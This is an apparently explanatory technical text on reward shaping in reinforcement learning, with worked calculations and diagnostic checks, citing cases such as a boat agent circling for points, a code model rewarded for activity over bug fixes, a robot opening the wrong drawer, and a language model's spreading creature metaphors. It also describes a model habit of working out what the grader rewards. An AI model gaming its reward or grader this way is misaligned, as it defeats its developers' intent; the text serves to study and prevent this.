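Suppose each step towards the goal earns 1 point and each step away earns nothing, so circling earns an average of half a point per step. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever is worth $0.5/(1 - 0.99) = 50$ points, by the same calculation as for the warehouse robot's loop.

If reaching the goal gives 30 points and ends the run, even a bicycle one step from the goal does better by turning away to ride the loop whenever $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 30, which means a discount factor above about 0.983. Engineers often adjust the discount factor to make training more stable. Here, raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 would double the value of the loop from 25 to 50, and a previously harmless bonus would reward the bicycle for avoiding the goal.

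A time limit also matters. With $T$ steps left, circling is worth $50\,(1 - 0.99^T)$, which exceeds 30 only if more than 91 steps remain. A policy that can tell how much time is left might therefore circle only when it gets near the goal unusually early. The behaviour would then be rare, even though circling gives the higher return every time that situation arises.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another case, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progressing around it. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

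The target points were the game's own score, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, but there was no separate reward for finishing. The designers would have had to add one before they could fix the problem by adjusting a shaping term.

### Shaping that cancels out

An obvious repair for the bicycle is to charge as much for a step away as a step closer pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out a general version of this idea. The designer chooses a *potential function* $\Phi$, which gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. *Potential-based shaping* then adds

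$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Their theorem says that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential function. (According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already published a version of this half of the theorem in 1975.)

To see why, add up the shaping rewards over a rollout of $T$ steps, discounting each as usual:

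$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last is added when the policy arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. If the rollout continues forever and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how policies rank. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics, which depends on where a path starts and ends, not on the route between.

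The same sum applies from any state and for any policy. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, so shaping shifts the value of every action in that state by the same amount and the advantages do not change. A policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is therefore just as close to optimal afterwards.

For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the goal, which makes it zero at the goal. From ten steps away, moving one step closer now earns $0.99 \times (-9) + 10 = 1.09$ points, and moving one step farther earns $0.99 \times (-11) + 10 = -0.89$. Riding straight to the goal and circling forever each earn 10 points of shaping in total. The goal itself is worth $30 \times 0.99^9$, or 27.4 points, from ten steps away. Riding to the goal is therefore worth 37.4 points, which is 27.4 more than circling, the same gap as without shaping.

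With discounting, a policy can still earn a small positive shaping reward from a loop, about 0.2 points in this example for one step out and one step back. An investigator who finds a positive sum around a loop should therefore compare it with what the policy would earn by finishing the task.

The loop test is simpler without discounting. Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues use a short track where each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 points for each step forward, a step forward and a step back earn $2 - 1 = 1$ point in total, so moving back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the shaping reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position, the step back loses 4 points and the pair totals $-2$, the same as without shaping.

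Ng and colleagues also showed that a designer who knows nothing about the environment must use potential-based shaping to guarantee that the shaping won't make the wrong behaviour optimal. Suppose a shaping term gives 2 points more for going through a warehouse's left corridor than its right one, although both take equally long and end in the same place. In a warehouse where the right corridor is better by 1 point without the term, adding the term makes the left corridor optimal.

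Their proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, even across the whole map. Jenner and colleagues weakened that assumption, proving that a designer who knows which moves are possible, such as steps between neighbouring squares of a grid, still has no other safe choice. They assume only that the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next.

But if the designer knows the whole environment, a term that is not potential-based may be safe. The original bicycle bonus does no harm at a discount factor of 0.95, where the loop is worth only 10 points. An investigator who finds such a term in the code has found a possible cause, but still has to calculate whether it adds enough reward to explain the behaviour.

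### Endings, time limits and changing potentials

When a rollout ends, the cancellation leaves the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$. *Terminal states*, where the rollout ends, therefore need a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. Müller and Kudenko (2025) say in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this also applies when a time limit cuts a training rollout short.

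A shaping reward can favour circling over delivery if the potential isn't reset to zero at the end of every episode. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points for a delivery and the potential beside the dock is 12. The code resets the potential to zero after a delivery but not when time runs out. A robot beside the dock with $k$ steps left gains 10 points but loses 12 points of potential if it delivers. If it circles until time runs out, it keeps the potential, which is worth $12 \times 0.99^k$ after discounting. That is more than 10 whenever 18 or fewer steps remain, so the reward favours circling only in rollouts where the robot arrives late.

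The plain approach bonus has the opposite pattern, because a loop needs plenty of time to add up. The time remaining when each saved failure begins can therefore help to distinguish the two faults. (Some training algorithms treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. In that case the potential cancels against the estimate, and resetting it to zero would introduce an error.)

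The potential may also change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on an earlier proof that the guarantee still holds in this case, so its method can keep improving the potential. But the proof requires each step to subtract the potential that the previous step added. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines whether such guarantees hold under common training practices, including reusing stored experience and rescaling rewards. Shaping rewards stored under an old potential may not cancel against newer ones. Clipping can also prevent cancellation, and is easier to check. If the code limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a robot can gain 12 points of shaping reward in small steps and lose only 1 when the rollout ends.

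A published method may also lack the guarantee claimed for it. Behboudian and colleagues examined *dynamic potential-based advice*, which turns arbitrary advice into a potential that depends on both the state and the action. Actions in the same state can then have different potentials, so the agent has to correct for the difference when it chooses. The method's inventors had argued that starting the potential at zero made this correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues proved that the correction is still needed, and found that without it bad advice changed the optimal policy. When they added it, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their own method lets advice bias the agent's choices directly and gradually reduces that bias to zero.

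### How shaping changes what the policy practises

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and real training rarely produces one. Along the way, a potential can strongly affect what the policy tries. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning with a table of values. Q-learning changes each value in proportion to an error, and with shaping that error is

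$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) .$$

Grouping each potential with the value of the same state turns it into

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big] ,$$

which is the error of a learner that gets no shaping but starts with the potential added to its initial values. Given the same experience, the two learners make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual rules, because the potential adds the same amount to every action in a state.

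A potential therefore works like an initial estimate of how valuable each state is. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose initial values are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If the initial values are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because the learner keeps trying actions whose values it has not yet lowered.

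A shaping term can cause a coverage failure without changing the optimal policy. Suppose the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the dock, and a shelf blocks one aisle, so the robot must back out to go around it. The potential falls all along the detour, so early in training the detour looks worse than staying at the shelf. If the robot seldom enters that aisle, training may end before it has learned to leave. It would then circle in front of the shelf even though backing out earns a higher return.

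High potentials can also cause problems. Suppose the potential beside the dock is 20 and a delivery still gives a reward of 10. By Wiewiora's result, the robot learns as if it had no shaping but had started with an estimate of 20 for every action there. When it tries a delivery, it lowers its estimate for delivering to 10, but its estimate for circling is still 20. Each update lowers the circling estimate by at most 1%, so the robot needs at least 69 updates to learn that delivering is better. In an ordinary state this happens quickly, but if the robot visits the state only ten times during training, it will still prefer circling when training ends. The behaviour would look like an effect of the reward, but more training from that state would remove it.

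Müller and Kudenko studied how a potential interacts with the initial values and the task reward. If every action starts at the same value $Q_0$, the first update raises an action's value above that of the untried ones only if its shaped reward is greater than $(1 - \gamma)\,Q_0$. At $Q_0 = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a shaped reward below 0.1 lowers the action's value, even if the action leads towards the goal.

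They demonstrated this in a 25-by-25 grid, using each state's true optimal value as its potential. With this potential, which should give the best possible guidance, every optimal action earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. When the initial values were 1 or −1, the agent still had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. At 1, it had to try every action in a state before it could recognise the best one, and at −1 it could settle on a poor action that it happened to try early. Starting at zero worked quickly, but performance took longer to become steady. Starting 0.01 away from zero fixed that.

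Potential-based shaping can even penalise progress. When the potential is positive, a step that raises it by less than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ receives a negative shaping reward. At a potential of 50 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.505, so a step that raises the potential by 0.5 receives a shaping reward of $-0.005$. The optimal policy stays the same because later steps make up for the loss, but an agent early in training has not yet learned to account for them.

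Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential of all non-terminal states by a constant to suit the initial values. But terminal states have to stay at zero, so a large shift makes every ending look either very attractive or very unattractive at first. They warn that agents may then rush to end the episode anywhere, or avoid ending it at all. The optimum does not change, so an investigator cannot detect this from the reward code and has to compare visit counts from training with and without the shaping term.

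In *RECREG* (2026), potential-based shaping made training worse in a gridworld with safety rules. It slightly destabilised one algorithm and left it with a suboptimal policy. With another algorithm, the agent learned to act as safely as possible and earned no reward. Cycle-based shaping worked well with both algorithms.

### Novelty bonuses

Agents often get an *intrinsic reward* for exploring, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This is also a shaping term, and it can distract the agent from its task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes and Roberts, 2024) cites an agent that earned reward wherever it was bad at predicting what would happen next. It became "addicted" to a screen of flashing images because it could never learn to predict them.

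Forbes and Roberts remove the incentive by taking back the whole bonus at the end of each episode. If the agent has received bonuses $F_0, F_1, \dots, F_{N-1}$, the final reward includes

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,n-N} F_n .$$

The discount at step $N$ multiplies this by $\gamma^N$, which leaves exactly the negative of the discounted sum of the bonuses, so the total is zero for every rollout. The proof requires that later actions cannot affect a bonus the agent has already received.

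The test used DoorKey, a grid game where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one setting, agents with the ordinary bonus took 60.5 steps per episode after training, and agents with the corrected bonus took 51.8. Agents without any bonus hardly learned and took about 635 steps. In an easier setting, agents without a bonus learned more slowly but ended up with the shortest routes, at 35.9 steps.

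Agents using the simple correction also failed to learn in two of the three settings, although the correction has the same theoretical guarantee. The correction applies one large penalty at the end, which probably makes it hard for the agent to work out which actions were good. Forbes and Roberts got the better results by subtracting the average bonus at each step, which left less to take back at the end.

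### Shaping terms in recent projects

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with *direct shaping*, which rewards the agent at every step for being in a desirable state. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a requested speed. Three shaping terms encouraged it to keep its body upright, stay at a certain height and hold its legs symmetrically. They trained ten policies with direct shaping, ten with the potential-based version of the same terms, and ten with neither.

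All three groups took about the same time to learn to run, so the potential brought little of the speed-up that earlier studies had found in simpler tasks. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Direct shaping did much worse at high weights, especially with the reward for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based version was far less sensitive to the weights. At normal weights, robots with direct shaping kept an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the term's target of 0.60, while those with the potential-based version averaged 0.639 metres.

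Robots trained without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this, and the potential-based group also earned slightly more of the original reward than the group without shaping. The inward-turned gait was therefore not the best policy even under the original reward. Jeon and colleagues think the gait helped the robots avoid falling early in training and then persisted. Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can change which policy training reaches, so it can remove an unintended behaviour and presumably can also introduce one.

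Their shaping did not strictly satisfy the theorem. Discounted potentials made training unstable, so they used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ while still discounting returns at 0.99. The difference is easy to work out, because

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s') .$$

The part in brackets is true potential-based shaping, and the rest is direct shaping at 1% of the weight. The direct term is small enough to explain why the weights mattered so little, but it could still matter in a task where the task reward is small and the agent can stay in a high-potential state for a long time.

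With language models, shaping often rewards signs of effort. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, using about 280 from the SWE-bench benchmark. The first reward was 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model almost never succeeded, and within 30 training steps its answers had shrunk to about four tokens.

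Later versions added shaping rewards for answer length, the number of commands run, the output produced and the presence of a code change. Together with other changes, these kept training stable until Verma stopped it at step 146. But only about 5% of rollouts passed any test, and the model was not fixing new bugs. Verma concludes that the shaping terms rewarded the model for activity instead of for fixing bugs.

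The training algorithm made that more likely. It compares several attempts at the same bug and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail the tests, the shaping terms determine which attempts it reinforces. The standard version of the algorithm also divides by the spread of scores within the group. When every attempt fails, cutting all the shaping terms to a tenth of their size changes nothing, because the spread shrinks by the same factor.

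The evidence that training increased the activity is weaker. Verma writes that the model made more edits and ran more tests, but the average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end. If the model had got better at collecting the shaping rewards, the average should have risen. The run also had other problems, including the small number of bugs and a model that may have been too weak for the task. Counts of commands and edits at each checkpoint would show whether the shaping terms had changed the behaviour or had merely failed to help.

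Language models now also write the code for other agents' shaping rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes two common faults in this code. In *reward flooding*, small bonuses accumulate until the agent can score well without completing the task. In the other, the code misinterprets the information the environment provides, so a bonus meant for picking up a key might never trigger.

In the paper, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for several grid games, and agents were trained on them with ten seeds. Shaping sometimes lowered the success rate. In a game with a gap in a wall of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping and 38.2% with a reward function written in one attempt. In the larger version of DoorKey, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% when the model could revise its code after short test runs and warnings about likely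 faults.

Controls in the same paper make it hard to attribute the improvement to the warnings about each run. A fixed description of common faults, given without diagnosing the particular run, produced much of the same improvement. When the one-shot and revised versions both started from the same detailed instructions, revision showed no reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models.

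The most useful result for diagnosis may be that success depended far more on the reward function than on the training seed. In the larger DoorKey, the standard deviation of success rates was 47.5 percentage points between generated reward functions and 0.3 points between training seeds. Retraining with new seeds under one bad reward function would therefore keep producing the same failure, so an investigator should also try a different reward function for the same task.

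Writing the generated advice as a potential function would limit the damage when the advice is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* does this with a model that judges images. A wrong judgement then cannot change which policy is best, but it can still slow learning or steer training away from important states.

### Checking one shaping term

These checks work best if the training code logs each reward term separately. A learned reward model scores whole answers and has no separate terms, so it needs other tests.

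1. Sum the term around a loop. Take a stretch of a saved failure that returns to nearly the same state, and add up the discounted reward. If the loop lasts $n$ steps and earns $S$, repeating it forever is worth $S/(1-\gamma^n)$. For the warehouse robot's loop, $S$ is 1.97 and the result is about 25.5, close to the earlier estimate of 25. Compare this with everything the policy would earn by finishing the task from the same state, and use the actual time limit if there is one.

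2. Check the endings. If the term is supposed to be potential-based, its discounted total over a complete rollout should be $-\Phi(s_0)$ whether the robot delivered, crashed or ran out of time. Rollouts from the same start should therefore all have the same total. Differences between them point to a terminal potential that is not zero, clipped rewards, or a shaping term that uses the wrong discount factor.

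3. Vary the weight. The calculation predicts where the behaviour should stop paying. The bicycle's loop is worth 50 points at full weight and the goal is worth 30, so circling should pay only if the weight is above 0.6. Retrain with several seeds at weights on both sides of that value. A potential-based term has no such threshold, though a change of weight may still affect what the agent explores.

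4. Vary the discount factor in the same way. The bicycle should circle at 0.99 and ride to the goal at 0.98. But this change also cuts the weight of a reward 100 steps away by almost two thirds, so make sure that the policy still pursues the goal. Keep visit counts for every retrained policy, because a behaviour can also disappear when a new weight or discount factor sends the agent to states it had hardly practised before.

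## Checking which behaviours the reward amplifies during training

Summing a shaping reward around a loop shows whether an optimal policy would loop. But training usually ends before a policy is optimal, and until then a behaviour can become more common without being the best choice, as long as it scores above the average of the rollouts it is compared with.

### Growth by beating the average

Suppose a robot has to pick up a particular object, and its rollouts from one scene fall into a few types. Let $p_i$ be the share of rollouts of type $i$ and $r_i$ their reward. In a simple model of training, each share changes at the rate

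$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j .$$

A type grows while its reward is above the average $\bar r$ and shrinks while it is below. The solution is

$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{r_j t}},$$

so each type's share is proportional to its starting share times $e$ to the power of its score times the training time. Time has no natural unit here, because a higher learning rate has the same effect as longer training.

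| Type of rollout | Score | Share at start | Share at time 3 | Share at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0.1 | 90% | 48.1% | 0.4% |
| Correct object | 0.9 | 8% | 47.1% | 98.4% |
| Wrong object | 0.6 | 2% | 4.8% | 1.2% |

The average reward at the start is 0.174, and picking up the wrong object scores far above that. The wrong-object share therefore rises until the average reaches 0.6, at about time 3.7, and then falls. If an engineer stops training at time 3, the success rate has risen from 8% to 47%, but the robot also picks up the wrong object more than twice as often as at the start, even though the reward ranked the correct object first throughout.

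The same formula describes a common way of training language models, which subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under that penalty gives each type a share proportional to $p_i(0)\,e^{r_i/\beta}$, so lowering $\beta$ has the same effect as training for longer.

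In real training, the ordinary policy gradient reinforces rare actions more slowly, which gives common behaviours an extra advantage. Suppose two behaviours both score 0.9 and start at 8% and 2% of attempts, while the remaining 90% make no progress. Their ratio stays at 4 to 1 under the simple rule, but under the ordinary gradient it reaches about 87 to 1 by the time the no-progress share has fallen to 1%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A low final rate is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour scored worse than others, because it may have started out rare.

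Scores also vary within a type, and as training goes on, a type's highest scores come to matter more than its average. Suppose half of the wrong-object rollouts score 1.0 and the other half 0.2, so that their average is still 0.6. At time 10 their share is 25% instead of 1.2%, and it is still rising, because the rollouts that score 1.0 outscore the correct ones.

The rule also leaves out behaviours the policy first learns during training. How much that matters depends on the task. *Select and Improve* (2026), which examines how training improves reasoning in language models, finds that improving a strategy can contribute less than selecting among strategies the model already has. When selection contributes more, an investigator can learn a lot about what training will amplify by examining the starting policy's rollouts.

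### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of a rollout against the written instruction. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the researchers counted a *wrong-object failure* when the robot opened that drawer further and failed at the requested task.

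The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Over five training runs with Robometer's reward, success rose by 10.2 percentage points on average and wrong-object failures by 10.9. In five more runs that used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Both groups had the same starting policy, training algorithm and amount of training, so the difference in reward caused the extra failures.

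Before trusting a learned reward, engineers commonly check that success rises during training and that the reward model scores successes above failures. Robometer passed both checks. If we draw one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer gives the success the higher score about 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot gets almost nothing done, and those are easy to recognise. When the robot fails by choosing the wrong object, the success scores higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-object failures make up only about 17% of all failures, so the overall figure would still be about 76% even if Robometer had ranked every one of them above every success.

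The growth rule explains why successes and wrong-object failures both rose. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all rollouts together 0.32, so opening the wrong drawer beat the average by almost as much as succeeding did. The training results fit this explanation. In runs from a second starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared each test scene before and after training. They found that 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures.

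With these average scores, the simple rule predicts that the wrong-object share climbs from 14% to about 37% before it starts to fall. Further training could therefore take a long time to remove the behaviour. Training more gently does not help, because it only slows the growth. The predicted sizes are rough, though. When the rule predicts 25% wrong-object failures, the level that training reached, it also predicts 33% success, but the trained policies succeeded only 27% of the time.

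The investigator has to work out which rollouts the behaviour competes with. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, next to a near-red decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so a robot that stopped stacking the decoy would stack the target instead. Decoy stacks should therefore be compared only with successful stacks. Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher, whichever cube the robot used, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would amplify the mistake only when the decoy was in that position.

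That prediction was right. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in the second position, and fell from 18% to zero with the cubes swapped. They also fell from 18% to zero in a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys. The researchers had predicted no growth there. The table shows the other comparisons.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average to beat | Prediction | Wrong-object share before and after training |
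|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B (another reward model) | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% |
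| Stacking, decoy in second position, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20% → 0% |

The predictions held in all nine studies, and the researchers made all but the first two in the table before training. This is good evidence for the rule, although all nine studies come from two simulated tasks and several share a starting policy. The check needs only 120 to 512 labelled rollouts of the starting policy, compared with 5,040 rollouts for one training run.

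Luo and colleagues tested the sizes of the predicted changes in a more restricted experiment. They froze the robot's network and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise inputs, each producing somewhat different movements. Predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings. With one algorithm, the selector settled on the highest-scoring inputs, wrong-object failures became dominant, and success fell. This is the late stage of the growth rule, when a behaviour's highest scores matter more than its average score.

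The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm. Its wrong-object rate was 8.3% with the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion. The success rate rose after both kinds of training, so an engineer who checked only that rate would have approved both policies.

The researchers repaired the reward by removing the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated rollout, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. A rollout that opened only the upper drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures hardly changed. When the researchers rendered the images again without resetting any objects, wrong-object failures still grew, so the reset,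 rather than the second rendering, prevented the increase. A simpler repair, cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful rollouts often nudged the other drawers.

### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

The behaviour that spreads in a language model can be as small as using one word more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This rise shows only that something about the model or its users had changed.

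The first real clue came with GPT-5.4. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with this personality as without it, since $(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) \approx 78$.

This is still a correlation. The instructions for that personality called for playful language, and people who choose it may ask about fantasy more often. Mentions dropped when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, which is better evidence that the setting produced many of them. But the drop does not show how the model learned the habit, because a personality prompt can bring out a word even if the reward did not reinforce it.

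OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to find outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compare their rewards with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was consistently higher for the outputs with either word.

It was important to compare outputs for the same task. Suppose a word appears in half the answers to an easy task, where answers with it score 0.8 and answers without it score 0.9. On a hard task, the word appears in a tenth of the answers, and answers score 0.2 with it and 0.3 without it. With equal numbers of answers to each task, answers with the word average 0.70 overall and the others average 0.51, only because the word is more common on the easy task. But training that compares answers to the same task would make the word rarer on both tasks.

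The reward scored outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. If these words had no effect on the reward, we would expect about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce at least 16 out of 21 about once in 75 times. The percentage does not measure the size of the advantage, and small advantages in many datasets could matter less than large ones in a few.

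The comparison also doesn't show exactly what the reward favoured. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways. This makes little difference to how the habit grows, because training reinforces every word in a high-scoring answer, but it could matter a great deal for a repair. OpenAI could test it by replacing the goblin in each answer with an equally playful image that involves no creature, then scoring both versions.

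None of this explains why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the prompt during training, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. We would expect this if training changed something that both settings share. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of a word raises a rate of 1% to about 2.7% and a rate of 0.01% to about 0.027%. The parallel rise suggests that the habit carried over but does not prove it, because another change that affected both settings could have had the same result.

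OpenAI also describes how later training can strengthen such a habit. Developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised training, and if some of those answers mention goblins, the next model is trained directly on the word. OpenAI found many creature words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning these creatures.

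For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing the creature words. Making both changes at once is sensible for a repair, but it cannot show how much each contributed. Filtering may not be enough, since distillation can pass on a trait even after developers remove the documents that obviously show it, as Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters*. OpenAI did not report retraining a model with only the Nerdy reward removed, which would have been the equivalent of the task-completion runs with the drawer robot. That test is the main evidence missing from an otherwise convincing case.

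### Measuring the pressure on a trait

The drawer robot and the goblins both fit an informal argument called the *behavioural selection model*. According to this argument, any pattern inside a network that affects its actions, from a simple habit to a long-term goal, gains influence when the actions it leads to earn reward. Which patterns the trained network ends up with depends on how strongly training selects each one and how common each was at the start.

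Different patterns that lead to the same actions earn the same reward. For example, a coding model that aims to write good code may earn the same reward as one that has learned hundreds of separate tricks.

Selection can also favour a general habit over skills that work on only one task. Suppose one rollout in 1,000 starts by working out what the grader rewards, and this initially raises the score. Training on one task adds 2 to the habit's log-odds before the model gets better at the task by other means and the advantage disappears. The habit then appears in only 0.7% of rollouts. If the model trains on four such tasks, and the habit carries over between them but the other skills do not, the total added is 8 and the habit appears in about 75% of rollouts. This is a toy calculation, and someone would have to measure how much the habit carries over in real models.

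Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about how traits spread with quantities that can be compared and tested, and to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

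The growth rule gives a simple way to estimate the direct pressure from the reward. If $p$ is the share of rollouts with a trait, and $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are the average rewards with and without it, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}) .$$

If the trait occurs in 2% of rollouts and raises the reward by 0.05, its share grows by about 0.1 percentage points per unit of time. The investigator should calculate this growth rate separately for each task or starting state and then average the results, for the same reason that OpenAI compared answers to the same task.

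This estimate is most useful when it differs from what happened. The Nerdy reward put no direct pressure on samples without the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words became more common in them. Unless another reward favoured those words there, the increase must have come from elsewhere, such as updates made under the Nerdy prompt. An investigator who checked only the setting where users complained might have wrongly ruled out the Nerdy reward as a cause.

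### Finding the part of the reward responsible

Many rewards are sums of several terms, and the total does not show which of them favours a behaviour. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), address this by training the value network to produce a separate estimate for each term. If $w_i$ is the weight of term $i$, the value of an action is

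$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is the total of that term alone that the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its current policy.

In the warehouse example with no penalty for stepping away from the dock and $\gamma = 0.99$, circling earns about 25 points, all from shaping. Going straight to the dock from two steps away earns about 1 point from shaping and 9.9 from the delivery. Circling therefore earns about 14 points more, because it gains 24 from shaping and loses 9.9 by missing the delivery. Breaking the difference down by reward term shows that shaping is responsible and how far its weight would have to fall before circling no longer earned more than delivering.

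A large value does not mean that a term affects the choice. If a term adds 100 points whatever the robot does, removing it changes nothing. (A correct potential-based shaping term shifts the value of every action in a state equally, for instance.) MacGlashan and colleagues therefore define a term's *influence* by how much the preferred change in the action would differ without it:

$$I_i(s) = \lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}(s,a) \rVert ,$$

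where $Q_{\neg i}$ is the value without term $i$. Since the two values differ only by $w_i Q_i$, influence measures how steeply that term's contribution changes with the action.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and a lunar lander. In one rollout, a two-legged walker got stuck at an obstacle and stood still, evidently to avoid falling. The reward for moving forward had dominated its choices for most of the rollout, but at the obstacle the penalty for falling became dominant. The same penalty also held walkers back early in training, when they fell often and seldom moved forward. When the researchers started with 1% of the penalty's weight and gradually raised it to full weight, the walkers made more progress.

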